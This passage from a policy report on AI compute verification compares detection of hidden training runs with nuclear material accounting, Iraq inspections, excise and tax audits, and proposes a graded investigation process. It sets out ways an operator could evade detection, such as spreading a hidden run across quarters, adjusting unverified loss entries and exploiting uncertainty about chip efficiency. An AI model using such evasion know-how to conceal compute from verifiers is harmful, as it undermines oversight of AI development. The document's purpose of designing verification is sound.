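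For an AI site, the counterpart of MUF is the compute the verifier expected minus the declared compute the operator can substantiate. At an MFU of 40%, the example site can perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Dividing the size of a hidden run by 3.29 gives the largest σ at which the verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting the run with a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Hidden run | Alarm threshold | Largest σ | σ as a share of the site's compute | σ in points of MFU |
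|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁵ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 10% | 4 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1% | 0.4 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 5 × 10²³ | 3.0 × 10²³ | 0.1% | 0.04 |

The last row is there because some proposals are much stricter than current law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². It estimates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Even with σ at 1%, a hidden run of that size would raise an alarm only a little over a third of the time.

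The next table converts some of the errors from earlier sections into σ to show how close the available methods are to these values. For chip-hours, it assumes that the verifier knows only that a site's MFU lies within a certain range, and that every value in the range is equally likely. For energy, it assumes that the errors in estimating FLOP on cooperative hardware follow a normal distribution.

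| Evidence | Approximate σ | Loss with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours, MFU between 38% and 43% | 3.6% | 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Chip-hours, MFU between 30% and 50% | 14% | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Energy, small hobbyist board | 5.6% | 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Energy, two V100s with a neural network | 15% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

Meta reported the first range for its largest Llama 3 model. A verifier with that narrow range could comfortably detect a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but not one of 10²⁵. With the wider range it could detect neither, and even that range excludes several sites whose MFU is public. The energy figures are for single jobs on small machines, and nobody has measured how much of the error is random and would cancel out at a large site.

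Combining the two tests would help if their errors were independent. A chip-hour estimate with a σ of 14% and an energy estimate with a σ of 15% would give a combined σ of about 10%, roughly what is needed for 10²⁶ FLOP. No such combination would bring σ close to 1%. The nuclear industry's standard for plutonium reprocessing is also 1%, but chemists can dissolve and weigh plutonium.

These figures also describe an honest operator whose efficiency the verifier does not know. If the operator exploits that uncertainty, the hidden-compute bound (β) for energy is the better guide. Its lowest value with today's laboratory measurements is 0.059, which corresponds to 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the example site.

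### Computation leaves no stock to weigh

MUF compares two estimates of the same material, and the closing stock is physical, so it can be measured again. At Tokai, two years of work costing $100 million recovered most of a 69 kg discrepancy as powder that could be weighed. An AI site has no closing stock of operations to measure. If 76 million chip-hours are unexplained at the end of the quarter, the verifier cannot inspect the servers to find out whether the chips were idle or training a model during those hours. The operator can present saved models and data to support the work it declared, but undeclared training produces a file that the operator can copy elsewhere and delete from the site.

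The chips themselves do form a stock. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 IAEA tools. For the itemised stock list used in the nuclear material balance, she proposes a confidential inventory of the hardware in a data centre. She rates its feasibility as low for now, because it would need a central body with the power to demand it. The chips are like countable nuclear items, for which the discrepancy should be zero, so the inventory would show if one was missing. It would not measure the work the chips did, which is more like nuclear material in powder or liquid form.

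The lack of a stock also affects the test's starting assumption. When no plutonium is missing and the instruments are well calibrated, the average MUF is zero. For compute, the average honest gap is zero only if the verifier has guessed the site's efficiency correctly. If the verifier assumes 40% and an honest site runs at 38%, the expected gap is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the alarm threshold for detecting a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run. With σ at 1%, this site would set off the alarm nearly every quarter, and searches would find nothing.

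Monitoring power patterns and limiting the connections between groups of chips are rough counterparts to the seals and cameras used in nuclear safeguards. But when a seal looks suspicious, nuclear inspectors can settle the matter by measuring the material behind it. If a power monitor detects a pattern typical of training and the operator says it came from a batch of inference, the verifier has to rely on records and re-runs, because a computation can't be measured after it has finished.

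### Errors that the operator chooses

The IAEA distinguishes between two ways a nuclear operator can hide a removal of material. In diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for), the operator keeps truthful records and relies on the measurement uncertainty, σ, being large enough to mask the loss. In the second, the operator falsifies the records, and inspectors have to detect this by measuring containers themselves. AI operators have the same two options. They can do the declared work more efficiently than the verifier thinks and use the compute they save for undisclosed training, or they can declare more work than they did.

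The agency uses the term "MUF tuners" for unverified entries, such as material discarded as waste, that an operator can adjust until the balance looks right. An AI site's operator could use outages, crashed jobs and abandoned experiments in the same way. These would be harder to check than nuclear waste, which still exists and can be measured, though with difficulty.

The larger difference is the main source of uncertainty. A plutonium plant's σ comes mostly from instruments and hard-to-measure materials, which inspectors can study with reference samples, while an AI site's σ comes mostly from the operator's choices about code, number formats and clock speeds. A 95% detection rate calculated from the spread among honest sites is therefore unreliable if the operator can choose settings at the favourable end of that spread.

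A safer rule treats the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Let *B* be the largest gap that an honest operator's choices could produce, and let σ cover only random measurement error. To keep false alarms at 5% even for the least efficient honest operator, the verifier must set the threshold at B + 1.645σ. A violator will run its declared work as efficiently as possible, so that it has no honest gap of its own. The loss that the verifier has a 95% chance of detecting is then

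L = B + 3.29σ.

For example, if honest MFU can differ by 5 points, *B* is 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With σ at 1%, *L* is 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and perfect instruments would reduce it only to 3.9 × 10²⁵. As in the chip-hour test, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP could stay hidden unless the range of honest MFU were narrower than 1.3 points. Better meters are therefore not worth buying until the verifier knows more about how the operator runs its chips.

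### What longer observation changes

Watching a site for longer is sometimes a remedy for a large σ. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese campaign group's page on the country's plutonium stock, notes that the books may show a small loss in one year and a small gain in another, and that losses of less than 8 kg a year could add up to more than 8 kg. The IAEA therefore keeps a running total of MUF and examines its trend.

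For the example site, assuming σ is 1% each quarter, the table gives the total hidden compute that the verifier would have a 95% chance of detecting over the whole period.

| Period | Compute at 40% MFU | Errors random | Same error every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| One year | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Four years | 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |

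When errors are random, the detectable loss shrinks as a percentage of the site's compute, from 3.3% over a quarter to 0.8% over four years, which makes it easier to catch an operator that diverts a steady share. But the detectable loss in FLOP still grows, and the legal thresholds are in FLOP. An operator that spread a run of 10²⁵ FLOP evenly over a year, rather than a quarter, would reduce its chance of setting off the alarm from about 95% to about 50%. If the verifier made the same error every quarter, the chance would fall to about 20%. Errors caused by the operator's own choices should be treated as repeating every quarter, because the operator can make the same choices indefinitely.

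Shorter periods have the opposite effect. A three-day run of 10²⁵ FLOP on every chip at the example site would be hard to miss in daily figures because the declared work would stop. Frequent balances force an operator who wants to hide a run to use only a small share of the site's compute each day. If it can hide 10%, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 29 days and a run of 10²⁶ takes about 290. At 1%, the smaller run takes about 290 days and the larger one about eight years, by which time the resulting model might be of little use.

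However, daily tests need a higher alarm threshold, because at a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest site would set off an alarm about 18 times a year. Even quarterly tests at 50 sites would produce ten false alarms a year, and each would take up inspectors' and engineers' time.

A long record is most useful for noticing change. If a site's ratio holds steady for a year and then drops, the verifier's constant errors cancel out in the comparison, so something at the site must have changed. Many possible reasons are innocent, such as a new model or an unreliable batch of chips. The method also fails if the hidden work began before the measurements did, or if the operator becomes more efficient without saying so.

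## What arms inspectors, excise officers and tax auditors did with unexplained gaps

Once a gap passes the alarm threshold, the verifier has to find out what caused it. Nuclear inspectors can measure the material again. Arms inspectors in Iraq, excise officers and tax auditors often could not, because the weapons, goods or takings they suspected had already left the premises or never appeared in the books. They had to work from the inputs, as a verifier of AI sites does.

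### Iraq's bacterial growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had to confirm that Iraq had given up its biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Until mid-1995, Iraq said that its biological work had been purely defensive research.

UNSCOM could not count bacteria that Iraq might have grown years earlier. It could try to count growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria, because Iraq had bought it abroad and foreign governments could help to trace the purchases. In autumn 1994, according to an account reproduced by FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, UNSCOM reviewed all its information and tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and medium that Iraq had acquired. In outline, such a balance is

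unexplained medium = medium acquired − medium still in store − medium used for declared civilian work.

Hospitals use small amounts of growth medium to identify infections, but Iraq had bought far more than its declared civilian work could explain. *Unveiling the horrors*, a 1995 magazine report in Down To Earth, put the amount in question at 17 tonnes.

UNSCOM then looked for other evidence through inspections and interviews with more than 50 Iraqi personnel. It had come to suspect a factory called Al Hakam in particular. Britain's later Iraq Inquiry quotes UNSCOM's conclusion that Iraq's biological declarations were "fundamentally wrong".

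In June 1995, UNSCOM told the United Nations that Iraq had offered to resolve the biological questions, but only after UNSCOM agreed that all other areas were closed. On 1 July, UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, announced that Iraq had provided information about its biological arsenal, including the whereabouts of the 17 tonnes. Much more emerged after Lieutenant General Hussein Kamal left Iraq in August and UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents. In October, UNSCOM reported that Iraq had decided to acknowledge an offensive programme (United Nations, 1995). The new information contradicted Iraq's earlier declarations and some of UNSCOM's own assessments. The material balance had helped to expose Iraq's lie, but it had not given an accurate picture of the programme.

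### Mistaking a gap for a stockpile

Iraq now admitted making 30,000 litres of concentrated biological agents. UNSCOM estimated that the true output of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin could have been two to four times what Iraq claimed. It never managed to narrow this range, and in 1999 it reported that it could not present a biological material balance because neither side of the balance had a firm basis (United Nations, 1999).

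In their 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, US intelligence analysts nevertheless cited the shortfall and judged that Iraq had biological weapons. A section of the US Senate's 2004 review, *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, takes its title from a sentence in that estimate. The word "stored" implies that the material still existed. UNSCOM's figures were for how much Iraq could have produced, and nobody could infer from them how much was left.

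After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, which led the search for the weapons, found no such stockpile. Iraq had probably destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s, without inspectors present or records good enough to prove it. ISG (2004) reported no conclusive evidence that Iraq had kept smallpox virus, and no direct evidence that it had used the growth medium it had made itself to produce anthrax after 1991. It did report activities suggesting that Iraq hoped to resume the programme one day.

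An AI verifier could easily make the same mistake of treating a maximum as an estimate. In the chip-hour test, 76 million unexplained chip-hours were enough for a hidden run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That figure is the most computation the operator could have done in those hours, not an estimate of what it did, and it is even weaker evidence that a finished model exists. Officials had good reason to distrust Iraq after 1995, but their distrust did not make the production estimates more accurate.

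### Alcohol from a distiller's wash

British excise law made a similar comparison a routine tax calculation. A distiller starts with wort, a sugary liquid that yeast ferments into wash. As the sugar becomes alcohol, the liquid gets less dense, so the fall in density shows roughly how much alcohol the wash contains. Excise officers measured density in degrees, with water at 1,000, and called the fall attenuation.

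The UK's *Alcoholic Liquor Duties Act 1979* originally assumed that every 100 gallons would yield one gallon of proof spirit, which is about 57% alcohol, for each 5 degrees of attenuation. A later metric version used pure alcohol:

expected alcohol = volume of wash × (attenuation ÷ 8) ÷ 100

Suppose a distillery fermented 100,000 litres and the density fell from 1,060 to 1,000 degrees. Under the law, the expected yield was 7,500 litres of alcohol. If the distillery could account for only 7,200, it owed duty on the missing 300 litres as well as on the spirit it had made. The officer did not have to prove that anyone had smuggled out the missing alcohol.

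The distiller declared the densities, but an officer could take readings before distillation. The officer's reading replaced the declared one only if it raised the expected yield. A separate regulation required distillers to get permission before using any ingredient that would prevent an accurate reading.

This ratio varies little because it depends on chemistry. A common brewers' formula gives about 7,900 litres for the same wash, so the legal figure left a margin of about 5% for ordinary losses. The law therefore favoured the distiller, whereas Baker and colleagues would set an AI site's expected efficiency high. The stakes justify the difference, because a distiller that hid 5% of its output cost the Treasury some duty, but 5% of the example site's compute at 40% utilisation is 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold.

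After Parliament replaced the Act in 2023, distillers still had to file a quarterly return of materials used and spirits produced, according to *Spirits production in the UK*, guidance that Britain's tax authority, HMRC, withdrew in 2025. The guidance warned that distillers might have to pay duty on losses without an acceptable explanation. Under HMRC's current guidance, *Irregularities, losses and deficiencies in approved premises*, producers must examine all losses critically and record the date and time of accidental ones. They owe no duty on an accidental loss if they satisfy HMRC that it happened on approved premises and that nobody consumed the alcohol.

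In *SPIR8200*, a staff manual page on lost wort, wash and spirits, HMRC withholds some of what its officers consider when they judge explanations for the losses. Secrecy makes it harder to tailor an excuse to the criteria, but rival states would probably insist on agreeing the criteria for AI sites in advance.

### Electricity per tonne of steel

Indian excise officers used a ratio much closer to the energy test for AI chips. Many small steelworks melt scrap and sponge iron (iron made from ore without melting it) in electric furnaces, and they owed duty on the ingots they made. Officers estimated a works' true output from its electricity bills:

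inferred output = electricity used ÷ expected electricity per tonne

In the leading case, officers accused R.A. Castings and another manufacturer of hiding production between 2001 and 2005. They assumed that production used 1,046 kWh of electricity per tonne, a figure from a report by Dr Batra of the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur. The excise tribunal threw out the resulting tax demands in 2008, and the Allahabad High Court upheld that decision in *Commissioner Of Central Excise v. R.a. Castings Private Limited* (2010). The Supreme Court rejected a further appeal in 2011.

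The tribunal held that electricity use could not be the only basis for a tax demand. It objected that officers had run no tests in the accused factories and had not investigated why they used so much power. Consumption differed between factories, between days and between batches on the same day. Excise rules also required officials to set an expected value and tell the manufacturer before investigating deviations, but they had not done so.

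In a later case before the same tribunal, CESTAT's *Commissioner Of Customs vs M/S. Venus Alloy Pvt. Ltd* (2012), officers applied the figure of 1,046 kWh per tonne to five years of electricity bills and inferred an output of 43,286 tonnes. Venus Alloy had declared 31,523 tonnes, 27% less than the inferred output. By these figures, the works used an average of about 1,436 kWh per declared tonne.

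Venus Alloy replied that the bills covered the whole factory, including pumps, hoists, compressors and a cooling system that drew power even when the furnace was off. An engineer certified that such equipment and electrical losses accounted for 35% of the total. That left 934 kWh per tonne for the furnace, within the IIT range. The official who first heard the case agreed that the IIT report covered only furnaces, and he found no direct evidence of secret sales. CESTAT upheld his decision to drop the demand.

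The mismatch between the factory's meter and the furnace's expected value is the same problem as an error in PUE at a data centre. The ruling does not prove that Venus Alloy was honest, because it was based on the lack of other evidence, and nobody appears to have metered the furnace separately.

CESTAT's *Kamal Kumar Bhuwalka Versus C.C.E.-Bangalore-I* (2019) has the most useful data on the normal range, from a survey of 42 furnaces by India's National Institute of Secondary Steel Technology. The table combines the survey with figures from the other cases. In one of these, available on Indian Kanoon, officials took the expected value from a survey at one works. Another, in Tax Management India, involved two works with very high averages.

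| Source of the figure | kWh per tonne |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum for melting mild steel | 400 |
| IIT Kanpur, scrap | 555–754 |
| IIT Kanpur, sponge iron | 815–1,046 |
| Survey at one works | 1,067 |
| National institute, practical conditions | About 1,427 |
| Venus Alloy, 2005–06 | 1,160–2,019 |
| 19 of the 42 surveyed furnaces | More than 1,500 |
| Averages at two accused works | 1,700 and 2,104 |

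If a works used 1,500 kWh per declared tonne, the officers' method would imply that it had made 43% more steel than it declared. The method would have flagged at least 19 of the survey's 42 furnaces for under-declaring. All 19 used 60–90% sponge iron, which probably explains much of the variation innocently. Some of it may still have been fraud, because a works that hides output also appears to use more electricity per tonne. A survey of AI sites' utilisation would have the same flaw if some sites were hiding work.

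Under an earlier tax scheme, the Bhuwalka company had claimed to use 500 kWh per tonne. It then used more than 700, which also counted against it. The company argued that nobody could have moved 33,000 tonnes of ingots in secret. CESTAT cancelled a demand for 77 million rupees because officials had found no unrecorded spending on production and no evidence of illicit removal.

The tribunal in R.A. Castings explained what would have persuaded it. It told officials to run tests on different dates in different factories, including those of the accused, and to base the expected value on the results. It also listed evidence that could support a charge of hidden production, such as unrecorded raw materials, gate records, statements from lorry drivers and payments from buyers. It wanted proof "to the hilt", which is a reasonable standard for imposing state penalties but far too strict for opening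 an investigation.

### Flour, cheese and restaurant sales

US tax auditors make the same kind of inference when a business's sales records are missing or unreliable. The manual of the IRS, the US tax agency, calls it the unit and volume method:

estimated sales = units sold × price per unit

Auditors can work out how much a business sold from something it had to buy. Courts have let the IRS estimate a cab driver's income from fuel costs, and a tavern's from the amount of liquor in each drink, with an allowance for spillage.

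The most detailed account is IRS's *Pizza Restaurant*, a guide based on a project in Rhode Island. Many owners there paid suppliers in cash and kept no receipts, so the agents obtained invoices from the suppliers. They also bought a large and a small plain pizza from each restaurant and sent them to a laboratory, which weighed the ingredients. The guide gives this example:

| Ingredient | Amount bought | Average per pizza | Pizzas |
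|---|---|---|---|
| Flour | 12,000 lb | 9.5 oz | 20,210 |
| Cheese | 9,000 lb | 7 oz | 20,571 |
| Sauce | 800 cans of 105 oz | 4 oz | 21,000 |

The three results are within 4% of each other. The agent multiplies the lowest by an average price of $6 to get $121,260. The Rhode Island agents usually allowed 10% for spoilage, which would reduce the estimate to about $109,000. They compared the result with the number of pizza boxes the restaurant had bought, and tried to confirm it with a separate method, such as analyzing bank deposits. If the estimates from different ingredients varied widely, the agents had probably missed a supplier or some cash purchases.

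The suppliers' invoices mattered because an owner could falsify both sides of the ratio. One owner understated purchases by more than $50,000 so that the profit margin looked normal despite the unreported sales. An AI operator could do the same by leaving some chips out of its inventory and not reporting the work they did.

By law, the IRS may use the method only if there is a reasonable likelihood of unreported income. A mismatch with industry averages is not enough unless the taxpayer refuses to cooperate. The manual recommends the method for businesses with few products and stable prices. Auditors take their expected values from the taxpayer's own business where possible. In one example, an auditor checks four sales by a piano dealer and finds an average markup of 51.7%, while the dealer's tax return implies 27%.

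A taxpayer can rebut the estimate by showing that the auditor used the wrong percentages or ignored spillage, breakage or theft. The taxpayer can also argue that the extra money came from a loan, a gift or savings. Auditors therefore ask about cash savings at the first interview, which makes them difficult to invent later. If the IRS reconstructs income solely from statistics about unrelated taxpayers, it bears the burden of proof.

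In *Maltese v. Commissioner* (1988), the US Tax Court accepted an estimate of a restaurant's pizza sales based on its flour purchases. But it criticised the IRS for taking its figures from retail chains without comparing their pizzas with the restaurant's. The laboratory tests in Rhode Island avoided this problem.

### What made a ratio convincing

The most reliable ratios normally varied little. The table compares the spread in three of these cases with that of the two AI ratios.

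| Ratio | Approximate spread |
|---|---|
| Alcohol from wash | 5% allowance for losses |
| Pizzas from ingredients | 4% between ingredients, plus 10% for spoilage |
| Electricity per tonne of steel | Factor of 3.8 (555–2,104 kWh) |
| MFU in large training runs | Factor of 3 (14–43%) |
| Energy per 16-bit operation on an A100 | Factor of 2 |

The range of the AI ratios is closer to that for steel than to that for spirits. Comparing only similar jobs would narrow it, just as calculating separate ranges for scrap and sponge iron does for steel, but the verifier would need to know more about each job.

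A benchmark's wide range matters less when the gap is very large. UNSCOM did not need a precise figure for hospital demand to see that tonnes of growth medium exceeded it. Similarly, an implied MFU of 3% at a site that declared only pretraining would be far below even the 14% for Reflection AI's troubled run. The verifier could reasonably demand an explanation without first refining its benchmark.

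Independent records of the input also helped, but they could not make up for a weak ratio between input and output. In the Venus Alloy case, the electricity bills came from the state electricity board, and the dispute was over how much steel the electricity should have produced. A verifier with trusted meters at an AI site would still face the same kind of dispute.

An explanation is most useful if the investigator can test it and the accused gives it before knowing what figure it has to match. Venus Alloy's engineer certified the 35% figure more than a year after officials had made their accusation and stated the expected value. The certificate may have been accurate, but a verifier of AI sites should ask for downtime and efficiency estimates before revealing its own calculation.

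The strongest supporting evidence does not depend on efficiency. For steel, it would have been an unrecorded lorry or a payment from a secret buyer. For an AI site, it might be a large file leaving the building, engineers working on an undeclared project, or spending on training data for a model the operator says does not exist.

These legal systems also differed on who bore the burden of proof. A British distiller automatically paid duty on the shortfall, while Indian officials had to prove that the missing steel had been made. AI ratios vary about as much as those for steel, so a gap should oblige the operator to answer questions, but the verifier should need other evidence before alleging a violation.

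### A graded response to a gap at an AI site

Suppose the example site's declared work implies an MFU of 33%, but the verifier expected 40%. The gap is 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 38 million chip-hours, which is just above the alarm threshold for detecting a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The verifier could respond in up to six steps, stopping as soon as one resolves the question.

| Step | What the verifier does | What could resolve the gap |
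|---|---|---|
| Recheck | Tests its meters and repeats the calculation | A mistake in the chip type, number format or meter reading |
| Request records | Asks the operator for an explanation by a set date | Outages that rack meters confirm |
| Re-run samples | Repeats more of the declared work and times it on the site's machines | Code that really runs at 33% |
| Interview staff | Questions engineers separately about the jobs they ran | Consistent accounts that match the records |
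| Inspect | Searches for unlisted equipment and adds closer meters | A fault that explains the lost chip-hours |
| Refer | Sends its findings to the governments or regulator in charge | A political or legal decision |

The operator should have to stop deleting records as soon as the alarm sounds, even while the verifier is still checking its own instruments. Otherwise, user data that the operator normally keeps for only a few days could be deleted before the verifier asks for it.

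The early steps need to take little effort because most alarms may be false. Baker and colleagues also start with simple requests for clarification. They cite arms control research that recommends a permanent commission of experts from both sides to deal promptly with ambiguities and technical violations. Such a commission would let an operator admit an embarrassing inefficiency without causing a diplomatic incident.

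If the answers are unsatisfactory, Baker and colleagues propose a focused investigation, which applies the usual checks more intensively to the suspicious machines, jobs or employees. For example, the verifier could re-run 299 random training segments instead of 59, which would give it a 95% chance of catching an operator that faked only 1% of them. In a run of 10,000 segments, that would take about 3% of the original compute, which is too much for routine checks but perhaps acceptable after an alarm. The verifier should also time the declared code on the operator's own machines on several dates, as the Indian tribunal wanted officials to do with furnaces.

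The verifier should hold interviews after the re-runs because it will then know which jobs to ask about. The pizza guide warns agents that an owner's representative usually knows little about daily operations. Similarly, at an AI site, the verifier should speak to the people who schedule jobs and replace broken chips, not only to the company's lawyers.

Inspection may require access that the operator would normally refuse. Baker and colleagues would increase that access gradually. Automated tests could first report more than a pass or fail, although even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm. People could then examine the declarations directly, starting with the operator's own employees who already have access. The verifier's staff would read the operator's code only as a last step.

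In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, a full shutdown would cost the example site $4.8 million a day. A shutdown would stop a violation in progress on the declared chips, but would not affect a model that the operator had already trained and copied elsewhere.

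Some cases will remain ambiguous after every step. An operator could exploit this by committing a series of small violations, none of them clear enough to punish. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest partial penalties, or penalties that apply only with some probability. If an agreement capped each operator's total compute, it could also adapt the distillery rule by counting part of the unexplained compute against the cap. Honest but inefficient operators would lose some of their allowance, so the deduction should probably start small and rise only if the gaps continue.

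When the verifier refers a case, it should report measurements separately from inferences. For the example site, it could report that 38 million chip-hours remain unexplained and that they could have supported at most 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation, then list the explanations investigators have tested. It should mention a hidden model only if investigators have found evidence of one.
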